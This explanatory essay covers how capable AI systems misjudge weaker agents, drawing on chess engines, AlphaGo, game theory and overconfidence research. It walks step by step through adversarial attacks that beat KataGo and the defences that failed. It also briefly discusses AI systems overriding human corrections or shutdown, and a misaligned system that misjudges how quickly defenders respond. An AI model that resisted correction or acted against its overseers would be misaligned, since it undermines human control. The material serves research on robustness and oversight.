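# Capable AI systems that underestimate humans and weaker agents

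## What does it mean for a capable system to underestimate a weaker agent?

AI systems now do better than people at many tasks, from chess to much of software engineering, but a system can be better at a task and still misjudge how well others will do at it. A strong system that underestimates people or weaker machines may lose to them, overrule them when they are right, or start a conflict with them that it cannot win. Researchers have no single name for this error, and the evidence about it is spread across game-playing programs, the psychology of overconfidence, tests on language models, and mathematical models of how a machine should treat human instructions.

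A 2008 chess game roughly illustrates the problem. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, played a three-minute game online against Rybka, the top chess program of the time. As Copeland recounts in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura locked the position so that neither side could make progress, then gave up both his rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was now ahead on material but could not break through. Under chess's fifty-move rule, either player can claim a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid that draw. This was a serious mistake, and with the program short of time, Nakamura broke through and checkmated it on move 271.

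Rybka was the stronger player, but it did not assess Nakamura's ability. Like other chess programs of its kind, it scored positions by a formula that gives rooks a lot of weight, and it looked ahead on the assumption that its opponent would choose the moves favored by the same formula. It therefore did not allow for a good plan that the formula scored badly. It is fair to object that Rybka misjudged the position rather than Nakamura, but it still passed up a draw because, by its scoring, a human had no way to punish it for doing so.

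A capable system underestimates a weaker agent when it believes the agent's ability is lower than it really is. The agent may be a person, a group, an institution or another program. "Weaker" means worse overall at the task in hand, so the agent may still be better at parts of it. A "belief" here can be a probability that the system states, a number that a programmer typed in, or an unwritten assumption that training left in the system's behaviour.

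### Which ability?

A claim that a system underestimates people is unclear unless it specifies which ability is underestimated. The obvious one is skill at the task, which is what chess ratings measure, but a system can also underestimate what people know. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions, imagine a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a history of severe reactions to it. An intern who knows the history should infer that the doctor probably does not, and should ask. If the doctor had already checked and ruled out the allergy, the intern would underestimate her by assuming she didn't know about it, and asking protects against that mistake too.

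Numbers and resources are another matter again. Critch and Krueger suggest estimating, from attackers' total computing power, whether hackers could retrain or reprogram a powerful AI system. An estimate that rested on the talent of one hacker would come out far too low for a thousand of them with rented machines. (They add that most real breaches come from flaws in the designers' assumptions, which no tally of computing power would catch.)

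A system can also misjudge a weaker agent's ability to notice and respond. A self-driving car that hands control to its driver must allow for the driver's reaction time. It hands over too late if it expects too much of the driver, but if it expects too little, it may keep control in situations the driver would have handled better.

Finally, quality of judgement is the ability to make good decisions, including decisions about one's own interests. Even justified confidence in one's own judgement does not settle who should decide. Critch and Krueger give the case of a doctor who is confident that a patient should take an anaesthetic and expects the patient to refuse. The law still requires the doctor to ask and to accept the answer.

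A system can be right about some of these abilities and badly wrong about others. For example, it might correctly predict that a person will lose every game of chess against it, but overlook that the person can unplug it.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Underrating others is easy to confuse with overrating oneself. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished the two in humans. They found that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, and they illustrated each with a quiz.

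Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he answered five questions out of ten correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too far above others. A student overplaces herself if she guesses that her score is the best in the class and half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether the estimate is high or low. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored five or more, the group was too sure, because at most about ten should have scored that high.

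Only overplacement involves another agent, and even then the system may be misjudging itself. A system can place itself too far ahead of an opponent by scoring itself at 9 when it deserves 7, or by scoring the opponent at 3 when the opponent deserves 5. Only the second error is underestimation in the sense used here.

Moore and Healy also explain how a reasonable person could underrate others. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 on a quiz, but the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8. A quiz-taker who senses that she got about 8 has three possible explanations for the extra three points: the quiz was easy, she is good at it, or her impression is wrong. If these three sources of variation are equally large, Bayes's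 rule (the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence) assigns one point to each. She estimates her own score at 7, adding a point for the easy quiz and a point for her ability. She estimates other people's scores at 6, because only the easiness of the quiz applies to them. She has underrated herself by one point and the others by two, so she ranks herself above people with whom she tied. On a hard quiz, the same reasoning leads people to conclude wrongly that they are worse than others.

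The theory is about people, and it applies to a machine only where the machine has better information about itself than about others, which is not a safe assumption. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) rate the difficulty of exam questions, then checked whether each model gave higher ratings to the questions it answered wrongly itself. On their measure, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The models averaged 0.56, and the best, GPT-5, reached 0.67. The test is indirect because the models were rating difficulty for students, but it gives little reason to credit them with much self-knowledge.

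### Right about the ranking, wrong about the opponent

A relative rating places an agent above or below the rater. An absolute rating is a judgement of how well the agent will do. The relative rating can be right while the absolute one is wrong, and this combination matters most for systems that are stronger than people.

Suppose a program wins 85 of every 100 contests against a human team but estimates its chance of winning at 99 in 100. It correctly ranks the team below itself. Suppose also that a win gains one point and a loss costs ten. The program then expects to gain 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89 points, per contest. Its true average is 0.85 − 1.50, or −0.65 points. The program will keep entering contests it ought to decline, and further proof that it is stronger than the team will not help, because its error is about how often it wins.

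The program lacks calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. A calibrated system wins about 99 of every 100 contests in which it gives itself a 99% chance.

### Beliefs about an opponent, and acting on them

In game theory, an opponent model is a system's set of beliefs, stated or built in, about how another agent will act. It can be as crude as a single number. Many chess programs have a setting called contempt, which Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes as the program's estimated superiority or inferiority to its opponent. The program uses it as the score of a draw. ChessBase's *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* describes a handicap match between a later version of Rybka and the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili, in which contempt was the program's only adjustment for playing a weaker opponent. The organisers set it at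 60% of a pawn so that the grandmaster could not get a draw once he had lost most of his head start.

The number can be too high or too low. The Chessprogramming wiki warns that a stronger program takes a risk when it avoids draws under the fifty-move rule, and calls this "too little respect". Its example of too much respect is the program Échec, which let a game at a 1990 championship end in a draw by repetition while it was about four pawns ahead.

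A best response is the action that does best given what a player believes the others will do. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player believes that the opponent shows rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the best response is paper, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%. But if the player always shows paper, an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. A player who always shows paper is in effect assuming that the opponent can't notice and respond.

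A more cautious player shows each sign a third of the time at random. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The random player breaks even against everybody, including opponents whom a bolder player could beat. Bolder play is riskier, and exploitability measures that risk as how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with equilibrium play. With one point at stake per round, always showing paper has an exploitability of one point, and random play has none.

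Self-play, which means training a game program on games against copies of itself, builds in an opponent model without anyone choosing it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by learning to play against versions of itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether this prepares a program for opponents who play quite differently. In Go, amateurs have beaten programs that are far stronger than any professional.

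### Can the stronger mind predict the weaker one?

People often assume that a strong mind can predict a weak one, but not the reverse. If so, underestimation should fade as systems improve.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a good argument for the part about weak minds, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot foresee all of Deep Blue's moves, even while growing surer of who will win.

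The argument has limits. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not knock the board over. A single move may also be easy to predict. *What a way to win*, a Chess.com report on a game between Rybka and another program, Zappa, describes how Zappa's human operator declined a draw in a position that Zappa could not win by ordinary means. He knew that Rybka was ahead on material and would therefore give up a pawn rather than let the fifty-move rule end the game in a draw.

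The converse of the Deep Blue argument does not follow. Someone who can predict a player's every move can play as well as that player, but being a stronger player does not enable someone to predict a weaker player's mistakes. A position may have one best move and thirty worse ones, and being good at chess means being good at finding the best move.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often chess programs chose the same move as human players, using about half a million positions from online games at each of nine skill levels. Versions of Stockfish, then the leading traditional engine, matched 33–41% of human moves. Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, matched at most 46%. The researchers then trained Maia, a network of the same general design, on human games instead of self-play and removed the look-ahead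 search. Maia matched up to 53% of moves, and each version best predicted players near the skill level it had learned from. Adding search back lowered the match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The strongest version of Stockfish predicted weak players' moves better than the deliberately weakened versions did, but it still missed most of them. Data about people closed part of the gap, though some of it may be permanent. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a successor program, reports that all the models it tested were worse at predicting poor moves, which tend to be more random than good ones.

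The same pattern appears outside chess. When Li and colleagues compared models' difficulty ratings with results from real students, GPT-5 ranked the questions less accurately than the older GPT-4.1 (average correlations of 0.34 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match). Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano imitated people better than the full-sized GPT-4.1. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that GPT-5 was hard to steer into judging games as a novice would.

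In most of these mistakes, however, the system overestimates people. The more advanced models in the exam study overestimated the students' ability. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing models' predictions with a large set of real human choices. The evidence against the supposed asymmetry therefore shows that strong systems judge people by the wrong standard, often their own, but it does not yet show that they underestimate people. A system that judges this way will overrate a person who blunders and underrate one who, like Nakamura, does well by means that the system scores as bad.

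### Three routes to harm

The most obvious way that underestimating a weaker agent does damage is by making the system lose a contest. The system takes a risk that would work only against a weaker opponent than the one it faces, and the opponent takes advantage of it. The system usually underestimates the opponent's skill, and the harm falls first on the system and on anyone who relied on it to win.

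A low opinion of human judgement can cause harm even when the system and the person are not in a contest. If someone presses an off switch or reverses a decision, the system may treat the correction as a mistake. Critch and Krueger discuss designs meant to prevent this, including a model in which a machine unsure of its own goals treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it should stop. They also point out that deference can go too far, since people could die if the system running a city's electrical grid shut down because one person told it to. Underestimating human judgement does harm in a narrower set of cases, when the system overrides a sound correction because it rates the person's judgement too low.

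In the remaining route, a system whose aims already clash with those of the people around it starts a conflict too early. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI abilities are uneven, so a model that excels in some areas might overestimate itself in others and fail in public. The post focuses on a system that misjudges itself, but misjudging its opponents would have the same effect. A system might judge its own hacking skill accurately and still act too soon if it expected the defenders to take a week to notice and they took an hour.

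## Why would a stronger agent misjudge a weaker one, and what does the mistake cost?

### Expecting others to think less

Economists use a guessing game to measure how deeply people expect one another to think. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so she picks two-thirds of that, or 33.3. If she expects everyone else to reason that way, she picks two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. Further steps give 14.8, then 9.9, and so on toward 0. Zero is the only Nash equilibrium, because at any higher number each player would want to go a little lower than the rest.

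This step-by-step account is called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, and each higher-level player chooses the best response to players exactly one level below.

In real groups, the average guess is well above zero, typically between 20 and 35, according to Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. Chief executives averaged 38, Caltech students 23, and game theorists, who know the equilibrium, 19. A player who picked 0 among the game theorists would have lost to anyone who picked 13, so a player can lose by overestimating the others. A player who guesses 22 may be unable to reason further, or may doubt that anyone else will.

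Camerer and his co-authors proposed a variation on level-k reasoning called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players believe that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do but know how common each shallower type is. The researchers found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the results of many games. At that average, the model predicts that 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. The table shows what each type guesses in a large group.

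| Steps of reasoning | Guess under level-k reasoning | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy model | Share of the group reasoning at least this deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) | 100% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 44% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 19% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 7% |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a two-step player thinks that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% take one step. She therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. The true average is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. She guesses too high because she overlooks the 44% of the group who think at least as far as she does.

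The last column shows that deeper thinkers overlook fewer people. A four-step player misses only 7% of an ordinary group, so in this model the strongest reasoners underestimate ordinary people least. They make large errors only among other strong reasoners. If the group averaged five steps, the same four-step player would overlook nearly three-quarters of it. Under level-k reasoning, the four-step player instead overestimates the others, guessing 9.9 because she assumes everyone else took three steps when most took one or none.

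Underestimation comes from the assumption that nobody else reasons as deeply as oneself, so neither version implies that a more capable system will rate people too low. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption by the limits of working memory and by evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried a version in which players knew that others reasoned as deeply as they did, and it fitted five sets of data less well. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports experiments designed to detect such "downward looking beliefs", which appeared in some games. When language models played the guessing game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), most of them guessed about 20 against people and much lower against other AI models.

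### Opponents missing from training

A program trained by self-play adjusts its estimate of a position toward the results of games that reach it. If the copies it plays against avoid a position, the program has no results to learn from and bases its estimate on positions that look similar. Its estimates also assume that both sides will keep playing as the copies did, so they give little weight to a plan that no copy would follow. The program's opponent model therefore lacks some human plans.

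In theory this need not matter, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent, even an unfamiliar one. But programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how programmers handle two-player no-limit poker, which has about 10^161 decision points. They shrink the game by grouping similar hands and similar bet sizes, solve the smaller game, and translate the solution back to the full one. If an opponent then bets an amount that the smaller game left out, the program has to treat it as some other amount.

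The problem also occurs in small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program trained to exploit weak players of Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Both the program and the baseline came close to equilibrium play without reaching it, but the program earned more than the baseline from every weak opponent in the test pool.

The choice of training opponents can therefore change both what a program is good at and how it plays. For example, according to Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, the version of Leela built for handicap chess makes moves that often work against people but that a player of its own strength would probably punish. We can't tell from this whether a program will overestimate or underestimate people.

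### Winning too often to learn

An agent that nearly always wins gets little information about how often it loses. Suppose a system estimates that it loses one contest in 1,000 when it actually loses one in 100. It has a 37% chance of winning all of its first 100 contests, and it needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. Its record would look excellent for most of that time. If a win earns one point and a loss deducts 500, the system gains half a point per contest by its own estimate, but it actually loses four on average.

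The record can also mislead if the early contests didn't matter to the other side. People who lose a hundred casual games to a machine may play better when they have a reason to prepare.

The closest experimental evidence on scarce feedback comes from poker. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built a program that tracks how often an opponent takes each action and acts on a departure from equilibrium only once it is unlikely to be due to chance. They compared it with an all-or-nothing rule that waits for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, the all-or-nothing rule never acted. Li and Huang's own program had trouble confirming weaknesses in short matches of a larger version of the game, a problem they call "confirmation starvation".

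Those programs overestimated weak opponents because they were slow to discover the weakness. With the same shortage of evidence, a system that starts out underestimating another agent would also be slow to correct its mistake, and it may act in ways that keep it from getting the evidence it needs. For example, a self-driving car that never hands control to its driver gets no data on how well the driver would have done.

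### What experts get wrong about beginners

The best-documented mistake human experts make about beginners is to expect too much of them. In the late 1990s, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. As the training company OpenSesame recounts, the more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time, and so overestimated the beginners. Asking the experts to recall their own early attempts did not correct the error.

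People who know something find it hard to predict the behaviour of people who don't, a pattern that economists and psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes the original experiment, in which one group of students predicted outcomes in 1980 without knowing them. A second group, who knew the outcomes, earned money for estimating those predictions. Their knowledge biased their estimates, and market incentives cut the error by about half. The article also mentions car sellers who overestimate how much buyers know about cars and therefore underestimate how much an ignorant buyer would pay.

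People also fail to anticipate this problem. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants had to predict how uninformed people would perform. Participants valued extra information even when having it lowered their earnings.

Tullis and Feder (2022) conclude that as people learn a subject, they lose the cues that used to tell them what is hard. As people in their study learned a set of facts, they got worse at predicting what beginners would know, even though they relied less on their own experience to do it. Making them rely on their own knowledge even less did not help. These results support lost cues over another explanation, that experts project their own knowledge onto others. Lost cues would also fit the finding that GPT-5 ranked exam questions by their difficulty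 for students less accurately than an older model did, although the exam study did not test this explanation. A system with no cues about people could overestimate or underestimate them.

Top performers also tend to overrate their peers. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies in which participants took tests of humour, grammar and logic and estimated how they had done. The top quarter placed themselves around the 70th to 75th percentile, when their scores put them at about the 87th (summarised in Ehrlinger et al., 2008). If capable AI systems make the same error, they will underestimate their lead over weaker agents.

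The participants who ranked themselves too far above others were the worst performers. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at about the 62nd. Much of this error came from misjudging their own scores. On the 20-question logic test, according to Scientific American, the bottom quarter got 10 right and thought they had got 14. The top quarter got 17 right and also thought they had got 14, which suggests that people of all abilities were guessing near the average.

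Even so, the result for poor performers may be more relevant to AI. Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice that they lack it. A system that is strong overall can be poor at one part of a task, and if their argument applies to machines, the system would be most likely to underrate people in that part. Rybka's loss to Nakamura fits this pattern. The program played locked positions badly because of its scoring formula, and it used the same formula to judge whether it was winning.

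### What a wrong belief costs

Misjudging other players can lose people money even when nobody is trying to trick them. Camerer and colleagues compared what people earned in five sets of experimental games with what they would have earned had they known how the others were going to play. That knowledge would have raised earnings by 13% in one set and more than doubled them in another. Players who followed the forecasts of the cognitive hierarchy model would have captured between 17% and 71% of the possible gain. Those who assumed equilibrium play would have captured at most 39%, and in one set they would have earned less than the real players did. These figures include every kind of misjudgement, including overestimating others.

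Camerer and colleagues discuss a betting game in which a player can lose by underestimating the other. One of four states, A to D, is chosen at random, and the first player learns only that it is A or B. If both players bet, the first wins 32 in state A and loses 28 in state B, which looks slightly favourable. But the second player knows when the state is A and would be foolish to bet then. In state B, the second player knows only that it is B or C and has a reasonable case for betting. So the first player can win only if the second makes an obvious blunder.

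In the experiment, 77% of first players bet anyway. No second player bet in state A, while 83% bet when they knew only that the state was B or C. A first player who assumed the second player would decide by coin toss would have expected to gain one point on average by betting. At the rates observed, betting lost an average of nearly 12 points.

Low expectations of others also hurt people who want the same thing. Suppose three players each choose between a safe option that yields 0.4 and a joint project that yields 1 if all three choose it and nothing otherwise. A player who thinks the other two choose at random sees a one-in-four chance that both will join. The project is then worth 0.25 to her, so she takes the safe option. If all three reason this way, each gets 0.4 instead of 1. Deeper thinkers in the cognitive hierarchy model do no better, because they expect the shallower ones to play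 safe. With only two players, each sees a one-in-two chance that the other will join, so the project is worth 0.5 and both choose it. This is one explanation for why larger groups cooperate less often in such games.

The error can do even more harm when the opponent is trying to win. Take the rock-paper-scissors player from the previous section, who plays at random until she notices that her opponent seems to favour rock. Suppose he has played rock in six of the first ten rounds. A purely random opponent would play rock at least that often about one time in 13, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. She decides he plays rock 60% of the time and the other signs 20% each, and switches to always playing paper.

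If she is right, she gains an average of 0.4 points a round. If he was pretending and now switches to scissors, she loses a full point every round, so four rounds would wipe out the four points she gains from ten rounds of correct exploitation. If the stakes can change, he might lose the ten low-stakes rounds on purpose and wait for a high-stakes one.

The pretence may not even hurt his results, because while she was playing at random, rock was as good as any other sign and he could show it as often as he liked. Game theorists call this the "get taught and exploited" problem, in which an opponent teaches a player a false pattern and then punishes the player for using it. A program is vulnerable to this if it settles on one model of its opponent and plays the best response to it. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that relying on a single model has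 worked against weak poker programs but may not be robust. A program can be exploited even when its model accurately summarizes everything the opponent has done so far.

### How much to stake on another's weakness

Playing at random forever would avoid this trap, but *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that it is not the best choice against an opponent who always shows rock. A sensible hedge between random play and always showing paper is for her to replace scissors, which loses to rock, with paper. She then shows paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third.

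| What she plays | Points per round if her belief is right | Points per round against the best counter | Best choice if the chance that she is right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sign a third of the time | 0 | 0 | below 56% |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | +0.27 | −0.33 | 56% to 83% |
| Always paper | +0.40 | −1.00 | above 83% |

The hedge keeps two-thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with one-third of the risk. It comes from planning for an opponent who might play as expected or might be free to make the most damaging moves, and the last column assumes that one of these is true. Tossing a coin each round to choose between paper and a random move is worse, because it halves both the gain and the risk.

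Li and Huang found a much better trade-off between gain and exploitability in poker. Against one opponent with large weaknesses, a strategy that assumed the two kinds of behaviour were equally likely earned 46% of the full gain with 6% of the exploitability. Mixing the full best response with equilibrium play, using the same information about the opponent, was far more exploitable (2.04 against 0.15 for their method). So a strong player can often profit from a weaker one without risking serious loss, and most of the danger comes from going from moderate to total reliance on the opponent's weakness.

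To hedge, the player has to know how likely her belief is to be right, and a system that underestimates its opponents may be overconfident about that too. Research on safe exploitation tries to remove the need for this judgement. Exploitation is safe if the player's average result never falls below what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm at first conjectured that a player could not safely exploit a weaker opponent, since any departure from equilibrium gives the opponent an opening. Their later paper *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) disproved the conjecture by showing that a player can bet on an opponent's weakness while risking only what the opponent has already given away.

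In the method Jeary and Turrini describe, the player keeps a running tally that starts at zero. After each round, she calculates her expected result given what the opponent did, subtracts the guaranteed value of the game, and adds the difference, which may be negative, to the tally. She also works out the best response to her model of the opponent and how much that response could lose in the worst case. If the tally covers that loss, she may play the response. Otherwise she returns to equilibrium play. Because she never risks more than the tally, it never falls below zero.

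In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, she never gets a chance to depart safely from random play. Every sign does equally well against random play, so the opponent cannot make a mistake that hurts his chances, and her tally stays at zero. Lucky wins add nothing, because the tally counts only the opponent's errors. But suppose the opponent can also make a fourth sign that loses to the other three. If he makes it once while she is playing at random, her tally rises to one point, and she can risk a round of paper, which loses one point at worst. If he plays scissors, her tally returns to zero, and she is no worse off than if she had never tried. If he plays rock, her tally rises to two.

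How weak the opponent looks has no direct effect on how much she may risk. If he loses nothing by pretending to be weak, she may risk nothing more, however convincing he is. If he does lose something, that loss covers what she could later lose to the trap. The method would have kept her from switching to always-paper after those six rocks in ten rounds. It would also have kept her from ever profiting if his fondness for rock was real, because a rule that is safe against a deceiver has to pass up some easy gains from an opponent who really is weak.

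The guarantee also depends on knowing an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for full-sized no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini instead start from an approximate strategy and guarantee only that exploitation will not make its worst case worse. Outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even an exact equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a substitute for games with more players or partly shared interests. The player assumes that each opponent will follow her model of him with some probability and otherwise play a best response. This again requires choosing the probability well.

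Li and Huang replace the strict guarantee with a fixed limit on expected loss. Their program can choose a strategy by any method, but it first calculates how much the strategy would lose to a perfect opponent and rejects it if the loss is over the limit. A mistaken belief about the opponent can then reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss past the limit. They found no violations in 36,000 test hands across three small games, including hands against adversaries that adapted to the program. A program that played the best response to what it had learned so far, without this check, lost an average of 0.66 chips a hand to one of the opponents.

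A check like this would be a strong protection against underestimating people because it does not rely on an estimate of their ability. It works for miniature poker because a computer can check every move the opponent could make. No one can list every move available to a company's security team or a government, and a calculation over an incomplete list has the same weakness as training against an incomplete set of opponents. For example, a chess program could prove that it is safe against every legal move, but the proof would not cover someone turning off the computer.

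## What do games between strong programs and weaker players show?

Games provide the clearest evidence of what happens when a strong system misjudges a weaker opponent, because wins are easy to count and many programs estimate their chance of winning after every move. Researchers can therefore check how high a program's estimate was just before it lost.

Several of the most useful cases come from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

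### A move with a 1-in-10,000 chance

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo won the first three. In the fourth, Lee turned the game around with move 78. Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000.

Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, wrote that the program made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply on move 87 (WGBH, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

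The low probability matters because of how these programs look ahead. A neural network suggests moves, and the program then simulates how the game might continue after them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used to decide which move to simulate next. It picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far. The other is a bonus equal to

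c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations run from the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose the program has run 10,000 simulations. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01c, while a move with a probability of 30% still has a bonus three times as large after 1,000 tries. The program may never try the unlikely move unless the likelier ones turn out badly. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong amateur, similarly concluded that few of AlphaGo's simulations would have included Lee's move before he played it.

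It is less clear that AlphaGo underestimated Lee. One surprising move doesn't prove a forecast of 1 in 10,000 wrong, and people may play such moves about that rarely. By Google's figures, AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game was just as unlikely to come from a human. AlphaGo went wrong by using a forecast of what people usually play to decide which moves to prepare for, because a top professional does the most damage with moves that other people would miss.

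AlphaGo failed to predict Lee's move and also misread the position that followed. Once the move was on the board, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it, but its estimate of its chance of winning did not collapse until move 87. After the game, beSUCCESS quoted David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that the program learned from self-play and that it was hard to know where the holes in its knowledge would be.

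### How a poor player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The training resembled KataGo's own, with a few changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but could not inspect its internal numbers. It began by playing at random against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

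Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. To win, it secured one corner, scattered some stones across KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too, ending the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, the scattered stones kept KataGo from getting points for its territory. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

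The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched program and trained a second adversary, which used a different method. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary ran only 600 simulations per move.

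Despite this record, the adversary is bad at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, including one of the researchers who made it. The adversary had learned something close to a best response to KataGo, and that response is of little use against anyone else.

An explainer for general readers, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, describes how a person can carry out the winning trick:

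1. Build a small group inside KataGo's territory, with just enough space inside it to be safe from capture.
2. Let KataGo surround the group, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring, so that it can't connect to KataGo's other stones.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time and capture it.

KataGo could often save the ring if it responded in time, but it tends to play small, non-urgent moves elsewhere, as Go programs do when they are far ahead. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates in the same games are less confident and change more slowly.

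Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that other players have since used the trick to beat other strong Go programs.

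### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. This eventually stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against an updated KataGo running only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

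In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they gave KataGo a different type of neural network. They then trained a new adversary to attack each defended program. The table gives the results of ring attacks.

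| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practice with newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

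Every defence in the table failed against an attacker who could train against the defended program. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the results don't show whether KataGo was becoming safer over time.

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time. The next adversary then made a ring of a slightly different size or put different stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one version did not carry over well to the next. The attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

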